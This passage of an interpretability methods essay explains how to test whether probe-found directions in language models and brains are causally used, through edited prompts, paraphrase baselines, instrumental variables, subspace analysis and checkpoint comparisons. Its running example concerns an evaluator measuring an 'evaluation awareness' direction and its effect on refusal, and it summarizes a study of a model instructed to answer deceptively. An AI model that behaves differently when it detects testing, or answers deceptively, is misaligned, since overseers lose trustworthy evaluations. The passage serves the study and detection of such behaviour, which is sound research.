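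An ordinary log might contain only the first and last rows, between which the projection rises by 6 and the log-odds by 5. That log would have the aliasing problem. Including the middle rows solves it because the two cues conflict there.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional correlate, so covering five yes-or-no attributes takes 32 kinds of prompt. An evaluator who can't write them all should prioritize prompts in which the concept conflicts with its most likely correlates.

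The probe has to stay frozen throughout, because a retrained probe may pick out a different direction from the one under test.

### Measuring a concept's effect on the output

Researchers first used edited inputs in this way to explain the outputs of classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

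CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is an image, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image while leaving the other concepts unchanged. This differs from comparing images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a network that sorted pictures of a single bar into horizontal and vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they switched a bar's colour, the network's prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. They also tried TCAV, a method that fits a direction for a concept and uses gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to movement along it. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. They think this was probably due to the correlation between colour and orientation.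 An investigator who can see gradients but not edit activations could therefore wrongly conclude from the gradient along a fitted direction that the network relies on a concept.

Removing a car from a street scene is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of realistic images that differed in one concept. They caution that such a model can learn the correlations in its training data and add a car whenever it is supposed to add a bicycle.

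For text, people can write the edits. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each, either the food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint and keep the remark about the rude waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled each aspect of each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

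Readers' ratings in the benchmark give a reference for how much each aspect should matter. Changing the food from bad to good raised readers' ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT model by 1.90. The same change in service raised the model's predictions by 1.42 stars, but readers' ratings by only 0.98.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether methods for explaining models could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. A simple matching method did at least as well as all the others, and better than TCAV. For a review with good food, it finds a different review with bad food and the same labels for everything else, and compares the model's outputs on the two. An evaluator with a fixed log can use matching too. However, four aspects cover most of what matters in a restaurant review, and prompts to a chatbot differ in far more ways.

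CaCE and CEBaB measure only a concept's effect on the model's output, without using activations. A large effect means that the model responds to the concept, but it does not show which direction the model uses to do so.

### Edits written by language models

Crowdworkers are slow and expensive, so most researchers now ask a language model to write the edits. How well this works depends on what they count as a correct edit. Earlier work found that model-written edits predicted the effects in CEBaB better than matching did. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on three new datasets covering disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence. The average error was 0.55 for model-written edits and 0.34 for the best matching method.

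Toker and colleagues instead built their reference texts from a causal model in which, for example, gender affects education and work experience. To change a candidate's gender, they recalculated everything that depends on it and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template, with no randomness in word choice. They suggest that language models did well on CEBaB by imitating the way people edit short texts, and that this skill does not carry over to effects defined by a causal model.

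The LIBERTy result matters less for testing a direction, because an edit could score badly on LIBERTy and still be a good minimal pair. A minimal pair is supposed to hold education fixed when gender changes, but LIBERTy's reference texts let education change too.

Two 2025 papers give more direct evidence on whether models can make small, clean changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, models had to alter a person's details so that their own prediction of that person's income flipped. With no limit on the size of the edits, 97.14% succeeded, but only 36.30% did when the models had to make the smallest change possible. This task is harder than changing a named attribute, because the model must also predict its own behaviour. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, a model inserted errors into scientific papers, and human annotators judged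 91.3% of the edits plausible but only 79.4% minimal.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports failures that are easy to catch: models sometimes return the original text unchanged or make a superficial edit, such as adding "not". Other failures require close reading. For *Walk the Talk?* (2025), researchers read 50 edited questions from each experiment. In a few, the model had changed the concept in one place but missed it in another, and in a few it had also changed a second concept. The researchers also found entangled concepts, where changing one necessarily changed the other.

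Each edit therefore needs two checks, one for whether the intended attribute changed and one for whether anything else did. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) does both. In its example, a model changes a soft papaya to a firm one, and the procedure accepts the new text only after checking that the fruit's colour hasn't changed. A second model can do much of the checking if people verify a sample. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), a researcher and a Claude model judged the same 50 edited reasoning steps and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). That supports using the model as a checker, but it doesn't measure how many of the edits were good.

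### Comparing each edit with a paraphrase

Even a well-checked edit changes more than the concept. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes which tokens the model receives, and models react to harmless rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* using 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and to 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent effect of gender could be a reaction to any change in wording.

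To address this, they compare every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. They match the shares because larger paraphrases have larger effects. When they raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%.

Yang and colleagues applied the paraphrase baseline to an earlier benchmark, which had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Of 120 statistical tests, only 5 remained significant, all for exaggerated language in the smaller of two Llama models. Repeated sampling of the unedited prompt was not an adequate substitute for paraphrases. Of 24 comparisons, 14 showed an effect when measured against sampling noise alone, but 12 of those effects disappeared under the paraphrase baseline.

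Strong effects still show up against the baseline. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers when the question was whether the patient was male. Investigators can also detect weak effects if they measure probabilities instead of final answers. In a Qwen model, rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. But the rewrite changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because few biographies were close enough to the decision boundary for that shift to change the answer.

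Paraphrases can alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the concept has no effect.

The effect of a targeted edit on the projection should also be compared with the effect of a paraphrase. If paraphrasing a prompt moves the projection by 1.5 on average, a targeted edit that moves it by 2 is weak evidence that the direction tracks the concept. Expressing each change of concept in several ways also helps keep the result from depending on one choice of words.

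### The edit as an instrumental variable

Under strong assumptions, the two effects of an edit are enough to calculate how much the output depends on the projection. The method, instrumental variable analysis, comes from economics, and it is the basis of the ratio of covariances that Jones and Kording describe. For a stimulus s, recorded activity r and behaviour b, the formula is:

effect of r on b = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

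In a language model, s is 1 for an edited prompt and 0 for the original, r is the projection, and b is an output such as the log-odds of refusal. Because s takes only two values, the ratio is the average change in the output divided by the average change in the projection.

To see why it can work, suppose that the edit moves the projection by α and that the output depends on the projection at a rate β:

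r = αs + u

b = βr + γu

The term u stands for everything else about the prompt, including hidden common causes that affect the output at a rate γ. An ordinary regression of b on r mixes β with the influence of u. The ratio avoids this because the investigator edits every prompt regardless of its other properties, which makes the edit uncorrelated with u. Therefore Cov(s, b) = β Cov(s, r), and dividing by Cov(s, r) gives β.

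The calculation assumes that the edit changes the projection and that the output changes in proportion to the projection. It also assumes that the investigator's choice of which version to edit is unrelated to anything else that affects the output, which paired prompts guarantee. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the edit affects the output only through the projection.

In the evaluator's table, turning a real request into a test raises the projection by 2 and the log-odds of refusal by 3. The ratio gives an effect of 3 / 2 = 1.5 per unit of projection. If 2 of the 3 units came through a bypass path, only 1 came through the projection, and the true effect is 1 / 2 = 0.5. In general, a bypass effect of δ changes the ratio to

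β + δ/α

so the error grows as the edit's effect on the projection shrinks, as it did for the weakly responding neuron in the earlier example.

Changing the wording of an input alters thousands of coordinates in every layer, and each altered direction could carry an effect to the output that bypasses the concept direction. Neuroscientists face the same problem with sensory stimuli. *An instrumental variable method for point processes* (2023) analyses an experiment on how activity in the olfactory bulb drives neurons in the piriform cortex. Changing the concentration of an odour would also have triggered other processes that adjust the brain's response to it, so the experimenters activated the bulb's neurons with one-second pulses of light instead. The light pulse is a better instrument because it is more selective, but it intervenes directly on neural activity, and an investigator who can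 only read activations can't do that.

### Testing the ratio with a second kind of edit

An investigator can still look for violations of the assumptions by making a different kind of edit. If both kinds satisfy the assumptions, they should give the same ratio. In the evaluator's table, changing the layout raises the projection by 4 and the log-odds by 2, a ratio of 0.5. Editing the test status gave a ratio of 1.5, so at least one of the two edits must affect refusal through a bypass path.

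The disagreement doesn't show which edit has effects that bypass the projection. The true effect could be 0.5, with 2 units of the test edit's effect bypassing the projection. It could be 1.5, in which case the layout edit would have raised the log-odds by 6 through the projection and lowered them by 4 through another path. It could also be zero, with both edits' effects bypassing the projection.

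A nonlinear response is another possible explanation. If refusal levelled off at high projections, a larger edit would give a smaller ratio even without a bypass path. The factorial design provides a partial check, because the layout edit in the table raises the log-odds by 2 whether the starting projection is 0 or 2. This counts against levelling off in that range.

If the evaluator can also measure the suspected bypass path, the two edits may be enough to separate the effects. Suppose a second direction represents harmful content. The test edit raises the projection onto it by 4, and the layout edit leaves it unchanged. With β for the effect of the direction under test and κ for the effect of the second direction, the two edits give

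2β + 4κ = 3

4β + 0κ = 2

and both β and κ are 0.5. This works only if there are at least as many independent kinds of edit as relevant directions, and if the evaluator has measured every direction that matters.

Agreement between edits is weak evidence when two signals rise and fall in a fixed proportion, because every edit then gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a third edit makes a prompt look slightly more like a test, raising the projection by 1 and the log-odds by 1.5. Its ratio is 1.5, the same as for the first test edit. But if it also raises the second direction by 2, the effect through the projection is again only 0.5 per unit. In the earlier systems A and B, edits that change the two coordinates equally would give a ratio of 1 for a in both systems, although B doesn't use a at all. Edits are most informative when they change the concept in very different ways, such as an explicit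 announcement in one and an implausible scenario in another.

A ratio near zero can also be useful. If an edit moves the projection far more than a paraphrase does but the output stays the same, the output probably does not depend on the projection, unless a bypass path happens to cancel the effect.

### A robot policy with swapped instructions

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) combined probing, edited inputs and steering to study π0.5, a model that turns camera images, readings of a robot's position and a written instruction into movements. They ran all the tests in simulation, on ten tasks such as putting a named fruit on a plate. The concept was task progress, which they defined as the fraction of time remaining in a successful demonstration, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

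They distinguish three properties of a signal:

- It is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it accurately on new data of the same kind as the training data.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value when someone changes the inputs on which the concept depends.
- It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the concept really had the new value.

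Progress was not weakly decodable, since a linear probe at the first layer of the model's language component explained 95% of its variance (R² = 0.95). More flexible probes did much worse when Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the result did not come from memorisation. Progress was also harder to decode from the raw inputs. On one task, a probe trained on the model's activations had an R² of 0.81 on unfamiliar episodes, while a probe trained on the raw observations failed completely. Probes were less accurate on the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from than on versions with robot training.

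To test strong decodability, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and left the images and position readings alone. A robot moving towards the pear has made no progress on fetching the apple. The first-layer probe failed the test because it gave almost the same output for both instructions. It had probably learned to read progress from vision alone.

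They then trained a new probe at layer 10 on pairs of activations from the same moment, one with the original instruction and one with the swapped noun, and labelled every swapped case as zero progress. The new probe reported almost no progress after a swap and followed progress under the original instruction, though much less accurately (R² = 0.33). When they trained such probes at every layer, the first five layers showed almost no sensitivity to the instruction.

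Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable, but this applies their definition loosely, because the definition requires the same probe to succeed without retraining and the layer-10 probe had been trained on noun swaps. Its success shows that some direction at that layer responds to the swaps. A signal for a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's movement could explain this success. Every swapped case had the same label, so the labels can't be used to distinguish such a signal from progress.

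The robot's behaviour complicates the result further. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped two objects, it grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise mostly went to the fruit's old location. They conclude that the policy had memorised the usual layout of the scene and was not following the instruction.

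The probe that failed the test was therefore closer to the policy's behaviour than the one that passed. The noun swap moved the layer-10 projection a long way but did not change the choice of fruit, so the ratio of the two effects is about zero. This suggests that the policy does not use the layer-10 signal to choose an object, though the signal could still affect something else, such as when the gripper opens. The evidence comes from ten episodes of a single task. The swap did not move the first-layer probe's projection or change the choice, so it provides no evidence about whether the policy uses that signal.

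Steering was the last test. To give the probe a chosen reading, Bhardwaj and colleagues added a multiple of its weights w to the activation z:

z′ = z + [(target value − current value) / ‖w‖²] w

They did this at the first layer, using that layer's probe and a target 20% further through the task. Separate probes at the later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from the later point in the demonstration. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is not steerable, but they point out that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of change.

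Steerability in their sense is also a stricter condition than use. A model could depend on a signal and still react to the edit in a way that doesn't match the real counterfactual, for example by moving erratically. They steered only along the first-layer direction, so nobody has tested by intervention whether the layer-10 direction, the one that responded to the instruction, affects the robot's actions.

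The first-layer probe was still useful. When Bhardwaj and colleagues blurred, recoloured or partly covered the camera images in the middle of a task, the probe's estimate of progress stalled. They built an alarm by comparing this estimate with the progress expected at that time. On kinds of disturbance that no detector had trained on, the alarm separated disturbed from normal episodes with an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.894 for the best detector trained on labelled disturbances. Such an alarm needs only a signal that varies reliably with the robot's situation, whether or not the policy uses that signal.

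## Following the direction into later layers and brain areas

Editing an input changes both the projection and the behaviour, but does not show what happens between them. If a system uses a direction, something downstream must respond to the signal along it. An investigator can look for that response in recordings from two brain areas or two layers of a network.

### Communication subspaces in the visual cortex

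In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) examined which patterns of V1 activity predict V2 activity, using populations of neurons recorded simultaneously in both areas. As in studies of choice correlation, they held the image fixed and used only the fluctuations between trials.

Let X hold the V1 activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the V2 activity. Ordinary regression finds a weight matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y. Reduced-rank regression adds the condition that every prediction must pass through only r numbers. It minimises

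‖Y − XUVᵀ‖²

where U and V have r columns each. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, give the solution in three steps:

1. Fit the ordinary regression, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Find the r principal components with the most variance in the predictions XW, and make them the columns of V.
3. Keep only the part of the prediction along those components, which gives the weights WVVᵀ, so U = WV.

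The investigator raises r until predictions on new data stop improving. The columns of U then span the communication subspace, the part of V1 activity that predicts V2 activity. Directions perpendicular to all of these columns are called private dimensions, and changes in V1 activity along them do not affect the predicted V2 activity.

Suppose V1 has three neurons with activities x₁, x₂ and x₃, and V2 has two neurons with activities x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ is enough to predict both V2 activities, so the communication subspace is the single direction (1, 1, 0). The direction (0, 0, 1) is private because the third neuron doesn't affect V2. The direction (1, −1, 0) is also private because, although the first two neurons both affect V2, their effects cancel along this direction.

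A private direction can still correlate with V2 activity. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with variances of 4 and 1, the correlation between x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ is 0.6. An investigator testing a concept direction v should therefore calculate Wᵀv, the predicted change in V2 for a step along v, instead of correlating the projection with V2 activity. For v = (1, −1, 0), the predicted change is zero.

Semedo (2018), in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures. He split the V1 neurons into a source group and a target group, and used the source group to predict both V2 and the target group:

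| | V2 | Target group in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variability predicted by the source group | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Predictive dimensions needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The source group predicted activity in V2 about as well as it predicted activity in the target group of other V1 neurons, but through fewer dimensions. V2 activity had more dimensions than the target group's activity, so simpler activity in V2 cannot explain the difference. The strongest activity patterns in V1 were not the best predictors of V2 activity, so the size of a signal in one area does not reliably show whether it reaches the next.

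A direction that looks private may still reach unrecorded neurons. Semedo simulated a target population that depended entirely on 10,000 source neurons, with no added noise. Recordings from 100 of them predicted only 10% of the target's variability. A direction that is private with respect to V2 may also carry a signal to another area. In the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, suggests that each downstream area could have its own subspace.

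Finding a direction inside the subspace is also limited evidence that V2 uses it. Wu and Pillow stress that the method is correlational, and a third area could drive both V1 and V2. The regression can also predict V1 from V2. In Semedo's recordings, V1 activity led V2 activity soon after the image appeared, but V2 led later.

The subspace may also change over time. The experiments in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* briefly silenced one of two visual areas in mice while recording from the other. The set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. A regression fitted to a whole trial would average over such changes.

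A response in V2 also doesn't show that the signal affects behaviour. Adam Kohn, another leader of the study, suggested to the Simons Foundation that researchers examine trials where an animal makes a mistake. If V1 activity on those trials lies mostly outside the communication subspace, the signal may not have reached V2. This analysis needs only recordings, but a lapse of attention might cause both the misalignment and the mistake.

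### Output-null activity in the motor cortex

In the motor cortex, a strong signal can have no immediate effect on the output. When a monkey knows where it will have to reach but must wait for a cue, its motor cortex is already active while its arm stays still. Kaufman and colleagues studied this activity in 2014 and proposed that the changes in individual neurons' activity cancel out in the combined signal to the muscles. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary on their work, contrasts this proposal with the previously standard view that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity and stays below the threshold for moving.

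Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by 5 spikes per second and the other falls by 5, the muscle's input stays the same, but a decoder can easily detect the difference between the two rates. If a matrix B converts activity into output, a direction v is output-null when Bv = 0 and output-potent when Bv ≠ 0.

If researchers know B, they can identify these directions exactly. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a known matrix converted ten dimensions of neural activity into the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor. This left eight output-null dimensions, in which changes in activity could not move the cursor. For natural movements, researchers have to estimate the dimensions from recordings. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, a study of mice, defined movement dimensions as those whose activity best matched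 activity in the motor nuclei that drive licking.

An output-null signal may still be used. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it does not drive the muscles directly. Suppose the motor cortex converts the difference between the two neurons' activity into a change in their sum when the cue arrives. The difference set up during preparation then determines the movement. An investigator who compared neural and muscle activity only at the same moment would wrongly call that difference a mere correlate.

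In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity has to be accurate along directions that will affect the coming movement and can vary freely along the rest.

Cancellation is only one possible explanation for the still arm, and Lebedev argues that the proposal appears to contradict some earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes another explanation from the eye movement system, where a brainstem circuit acts as a gate. Activity along an output-potent direction has no effect until the gate opens. A missing response during preparation therefore doesn't show that the direction is output-null, and it is worth checking for a response at other times and in other tasks.

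### Persistence in a transformer

V1 and V2 consist of different cells, so a signal from V1 needs some connection to reach V2. A transformer's layers are not separate in this way. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write as

r_(k+1) = r_k + Δ_k

Here r_k is the activation entering layer k, and Δ_k is what the layer adds. If the projection onto v is 3 at layer 10 and layers 10 through 19 add nothing along v, the projection is still 3 at layer 20. A probe fitted at layer 10 would still work at layer 20, and a regression from layer 10 to layer 20 would predict the projection perfectly. Both results would hold even if no component had responded to the signal.

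To find a response, the investigator has to remove what the residual stream carried over. Suppose an evaluator has a direction for evaluation awareness and another for refusal, and compares two groups of matched prompts:

| Evaluation-awareness projection, layer 10 | Refusal projection, layer 10 | Refusal projection, layer 20 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

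The two groups differ by 1 along the refusal direction at layer 10 and by 5 at layer 20. The layers in between therefore added 4, which is one unit for each unit of evaluation-awareness projection. Persistence of the layer 10 difference cannot explain this increase.

The layers might still be responding to some other signal that varies with evaluation awareness across these prompts. To check this, the evaluator can regress the layers' contribution on the whole layer-10 activation and then calculate the predicted effect of a step along v, as for V1 and V2. This requires prompts on which the competing signals differ, as well as the activations at earlier tokens.

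Signals that move between tokens give another kind of evidence. The residual stream carries a signal forward only at its own token position, so information can reach a later token only through attention. In layer 10, for example, the projection might be high at the word "benchmark" and near zero at the last token, but in layer 20 it might be high at the last token too. Some component must have used information from "benchmark" or the tokens in between to produce this change. But attention may have copied a different direction, from which a later layer recomputed the concept.

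A third complication is that most transformers rescale an activation before each component receives it. A very large signal along v then shrinks the signals along other directions, and can change what later layers add even if their weights ignore v. This effect is real, but it comes from the signal's size and not from the concept. To check for this, an evaluator can compare v with control directions along which the activations vary by the same amount.

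### Alignment with downstream weights

With access to the weights, an investigator can calculate which components can respond to a direction. If a component multiplies the activation by a matrix M, adding the unit vector v to the activation changes the result by Mv. When Mv is zero, the change has no effect through that matrix. If Mv were zero for every matrix that receives the residual stream after the layer in question, ablating v could affect the output only through the rescaling.

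The values are rarely zero, so they need a baseline. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. A similarity of 0.1 between v and a component's input weights would be about six times that size. Directions fitted to unrelated concepts are a stricter baseline than random ones, because activations and weights may both lie mostly along the same small set of directions.

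Strong alignment shows that a component could respond to v, but it may not do so on real prompts. Suppose a unit subtracts 10 from the projection onto v and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Its weights align perfectly with v, but if projections range from 0 to 6, the unit never responds. Similarly, an attention head may have weights that would copy v but put no attention weight on the token that carries it.

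Alignment with the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into scores for each possible next token, is more direct evidence that a direction is used. If a signal persists to the last layer and the matrix responds to it, the signal affects the output without further processing by the layers in between. Poor alignment is weaker evidence that the direction is unused, because a direction with no immediate effect on the output may be an input to a later step, as preparatory activity in the motor cortex is.

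Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature must occupy the same subspace in every context if linear components are to decode it. Their proof assumes that one fixed linear readout recovers the feature in all contexts, which is most of the conclusion. The proof also doesn't imply that any downstream component reads from a direction found by a probe.

Nonlinear components may not need a linear direction. When Saurez and colleagues gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage and trained it on modular division, it reached about 95% accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% in runs where the network had not organised its numbers in a circle. So failing to find a linear direction doesn't show that a network lacks the information or doesn't use it.

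A gradient combines the effects of all the downstream weights at the activations that occur. It would correctly be zero for the unit that never responds, but it is a guide only to the effects of small changes in the activations.

### Comparing a probe's features with the model's

*Decodability is Not Causality* compared alignment and gradients with the results of ablation in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements as true or false. The truth direction came from earlier work and separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

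The study broke the layer's activations into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions. It then ranked the features twice, once by their alignment with the truth direction and once by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature.

The rankings had little in common. Their top 100s shared only 12 features, though this is more than the 0.61 expected by chance, and the rank correlation across features was 0.10. The shared fraction was between 11% and 14% whether the lists held 16 features or 200.

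In an ablation test, removing features that ranked high for both alignment and gradient flipped 13% of the model's answers when the set had 16 features and 27% when it had 54. Removing probe-only features, which ranked high for alignment but not for gradient, flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output.

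The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller in the robustness checks. Over five resamples of the data, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given prompt and removing them changes nothing.

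The model still used the truth direction in this task, since ablating the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. But the direction's geometry failed to identify the features responsible. Gradients alone did no better, as the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers.

The researchers selected the best set of 16 features, the one that flipped 17.6% of answers, without using gradients or interventions. They chose features by how much each contributed to the probe's score on real prompts, which depends on both its alignment and how strongly it fired. Only 3 of them were also among the 16 most aligned features. An evaluator with activations and a suitable autoencoder could make the same selection, but only ablation showed that this set worked better than the others.

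In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the features pushed the model towards answering "True". Removing them did not make the model honest, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, and may not hold elsewhere.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation in two smaller models. The study traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score almost the same.

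Truthfulness showed more overlap. Removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases, and removing the features common to both changed it in 67%. Part of the separation arises because Palit and colleagues chose each set for contributing to one result and not the other. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. After the ablation, a model that has just read a toxic quotation may continue with the same word but write something different a sentence later.

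## Comparing the direction with the capability across checkpoints and models

The tests so far examine a system at one point in its history. An investigator with earlier checkpoints, recordings from an animal in training, or several different models can also compare them. If a capability depends on a direction, the two should tend to appear, strengthen and fail together.

The order in which the direction and the capability appear is more informative when the capability appears first. If a model can perform the task at a checkpoint where a well-fitted linear probe finds nothing, it either doesn't need the signal or holds it in a form the probe misses. Finding the direction first rules out little, because a layer can carry information for thousands of training steps before later layers respond to it, if they ever do.

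A simple formula shows why the comparison can mislead in both directions. Let s be the strength of the signal, such as the difference in average projection between prompts with and without the concept. Let β be how strongly later layers respond to it, and let the behaviour be b = βs. From one checkpoint to the next, behaviour changes by

Δb = βΔs + sΔβ + ΔβΔs

where β and s are the values at the earlier checkpoint. An investigator with read-only access can measure s and b but not β. If s stays at 4 while β grows from 0.1 to 1, behaviour grows from 0.4 to 4 although the signal never changed, so a direction that the model uses can fail to strengthen with the capability. A direction with β = 0 can also strengthen alongside a capability that depends on something else, because training improves many things at once.

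### A procedure for checkpoints

The comparison needs more care than plotting probe accuracy against task accuracy. It has six steps:

1. Choose test items and keep them the same at every checkpoint, separate from the examples that train the probe. They should be hard enough that neither the probe nor the model gets nearly all of them right, and they should include cases where the concept conflicts with its likely correlates.
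2. Refit one probe at every checkpoint and keep another frozen. The refitted probe shows whether the information is present, and the frozen one shows whether it still lies along the same direction. Suppose the difference between the two group averages keeps its length of 4 but rotates by 60°. A refitted difference of means still gives a gap of 4, while the frozen direction gives 4 × cos 60° = 2.
3. Measure both the signal and the behaviour on continuous scales. In small transformers learning arithmetic and similar tasks, Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that the log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy alone would have made gradual learning look sudden.
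4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. When Billa did this, the step at which a model acquired a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. This variation is useful, because at any given step some runs will be ahead of others. If the runs with the stronger signal also perform better at the same step, the length of training can't explain the relationship.
5. Compare changes between checkpoints as well as levels, and allow for a delay between a change in the signal and a change in behaviour.
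6. Put control directions and unrelated concepts through the same comparison. If the capability follows them equally well, its relationship with the direction of interest is probably just a sign of general progress.

A frozen linear probe may stop working after much further training of the model. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes on checkpoints of Olmo 3 to predict whether the model would solve a given problem, and found that probes from early checkpoints also worked on later ones. But their best probes were small transformers that read many layers. At one pretraining checkpoint, these averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe. A probe trained to predict success may also be detecting how hard the problem is.

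### Levels and changes in a five-checkpoint example

Suppose a model learns to pick the larger of two quantities, and the direction under test stands for "the first is larger". The investigator records the gap in average projection between problems where this is true and problems where it is false, along with the log-odds of a correct answer:

| Checkpoint | Projection gap | Log-odds of a correct answer | Change in gap | Change in log-odds |
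|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Both quantities rise throughout, and their levels have a correlation of 0.94, but their changes have a correlation of zero. The log-odds rose by an average of 1 whether the gap grew by 3 or by 1. The high correlation between levels reflects only the shared upward trend, and almost any two quantities that drift the same way would show a similar correlation.

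However, the zero doesn't show that the direction is unused, because four changes are very few and β may have varied between checkpoints. Subtracting also adds noise. If each measurement of the gap has a standard error of 0.5, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 0.71, so real changes smaller than that are hard to see. This problem is worst for checkpoints close together in training, because the true changes between them are small.

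Two checkpoints give only one change to compare, so any two quantities that both rise will appear to track each other. Heidari's comparison of base and fine-tuned Olmo models had this limitation. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would have shown whether the signal and the aware replies increased at the same time.

A period in which the capability gets worse is especially useful because most things in a model improve during training. If the projection gap shrinks when the capability fails and grows back when it recovers, general progress is a much less plausible explanation for the two changing together, and few other shared trends would explain it.

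### Answers that a probe finds before the model does

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, sorting, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. The longest runs had 256 checkpoints. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. For the five smaller sizes, Billa used a linear probe on the final layer at each checkpoint to predict the correct output token.

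At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probe scored higher than the model on all eight tasks at all five sizes. In the smallest model, the probe scored 81% on copying and the model scored zero. In the 85-million-parameter model, the probe scored 84% on addition and the model scored 48%.

The two scores measure different things, because Billa scored the probe on single tokens and the model on whole answers. The models write one character at a time, and the answer to a parity problem is either ODD or EVEN. A model that guesses gets half the answers right. But if the correct first letter is already in the text, the remaining letters are certain, so a model that guesses only the first letter would get an average of six of the seven letters in the two words right, or 86%. The probes scored between 87% and 94% on parity, not far above that.

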